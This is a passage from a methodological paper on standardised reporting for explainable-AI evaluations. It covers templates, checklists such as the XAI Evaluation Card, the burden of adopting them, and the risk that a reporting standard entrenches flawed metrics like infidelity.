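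Templates did better in *Enhancing reporting through structure*. Master's students who used them reported 1.79 more of ten core items in their trial protocols than earlier students had. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The paper concludes from earlier studies that the most successful approaches help authors while they are writing or involve guideline experts in peer review. Hair and colleagues also cite evidence that reporting improved at *Nature* journals after the journals made a checklist compulsory at the first revision.

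Box-ticking is therefore a good objection to a form that nobody reads. A reviewer could check two or three entries in the minimum record, such as the reference input, the judge's prompt and the number of independent cases, against the paper and code. These entries should be facts that two reviewers would record in the same way. *AID-RT* describes a study in which six researchers scored ten radiotherapy papers against two medical guidelines and agreed no better than chance. Reviewers can check "state the fill-in" more consistently than "describe the method adequately".

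### Burden and adoption

The five templates are recent proposals, and the papers that introduce them do not show that other researchers have adopted them. Sarpong and Commey stress that no research community has ratified their checklist. Gipiškis and Kurasova want conferences to add the XAI Evaluation Card to their existing reproducibility checklists, starting with workshops. They also suggest that a language model could draft the factual fields from the paper, while authors write the entries that need judgement, such as gaming risk.

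Reuel and colleagues go further and fill in most of their database automatically, because few people adopted earlier forms that required manual entry. One field, which records whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, relies on developers to volunteer the information. That field was empty throughout the database, but the system was new and developers had had little time to respond.

Writing the record need not take long, since Sarpong and Commey's entries for the credit model fit in one paragraph. Running the missing tests could take much longer, and some would be expensive for large models. A requirement to report what researchers did is therefore much easier to meet than a requirement to run every test, and it would still help readers decide how far to trust a result.

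### Standards and unsound metrics

A standard could also entrench metrics before anyone has validated them. If every paper had to report infidelity, researchers would design methods to score well on it, even if the metric were flawed. The XAI Evaluation Card avoids this by not prescribing any metric, and it lets authors mark a field as not applicable if they explain why. The minimum record should follow both practices and carry a version number, so that it can be revised as knowledge improves. CONSORT's developers have revised their standard several times.

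A complete report can still rest on an invalid metric, which is a harder problem. Infidelity suits slopes better than it suits Shapley values, so the credit example could satisfy the faithfulness part of item 9 by reporting infidelity, even though that metric does not match its method. Adding a stability metric would complete the item without correcting the mismatch.

A common report would expose an unsuitable metric only if authors had to explain why the metric tests their claim. *Position* (2026) proposes a checklist that covers the quality of the research as well as its reporting. Its items include whether the faithfulness tests match the stated purpose of the explanation and whether people tested the method in its intended setting. Reviewers would need to check both research quality and reporting, since they can't judge whether a metric suits its purpose if the paper doesn't state the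 purpose or fully describe the metric.
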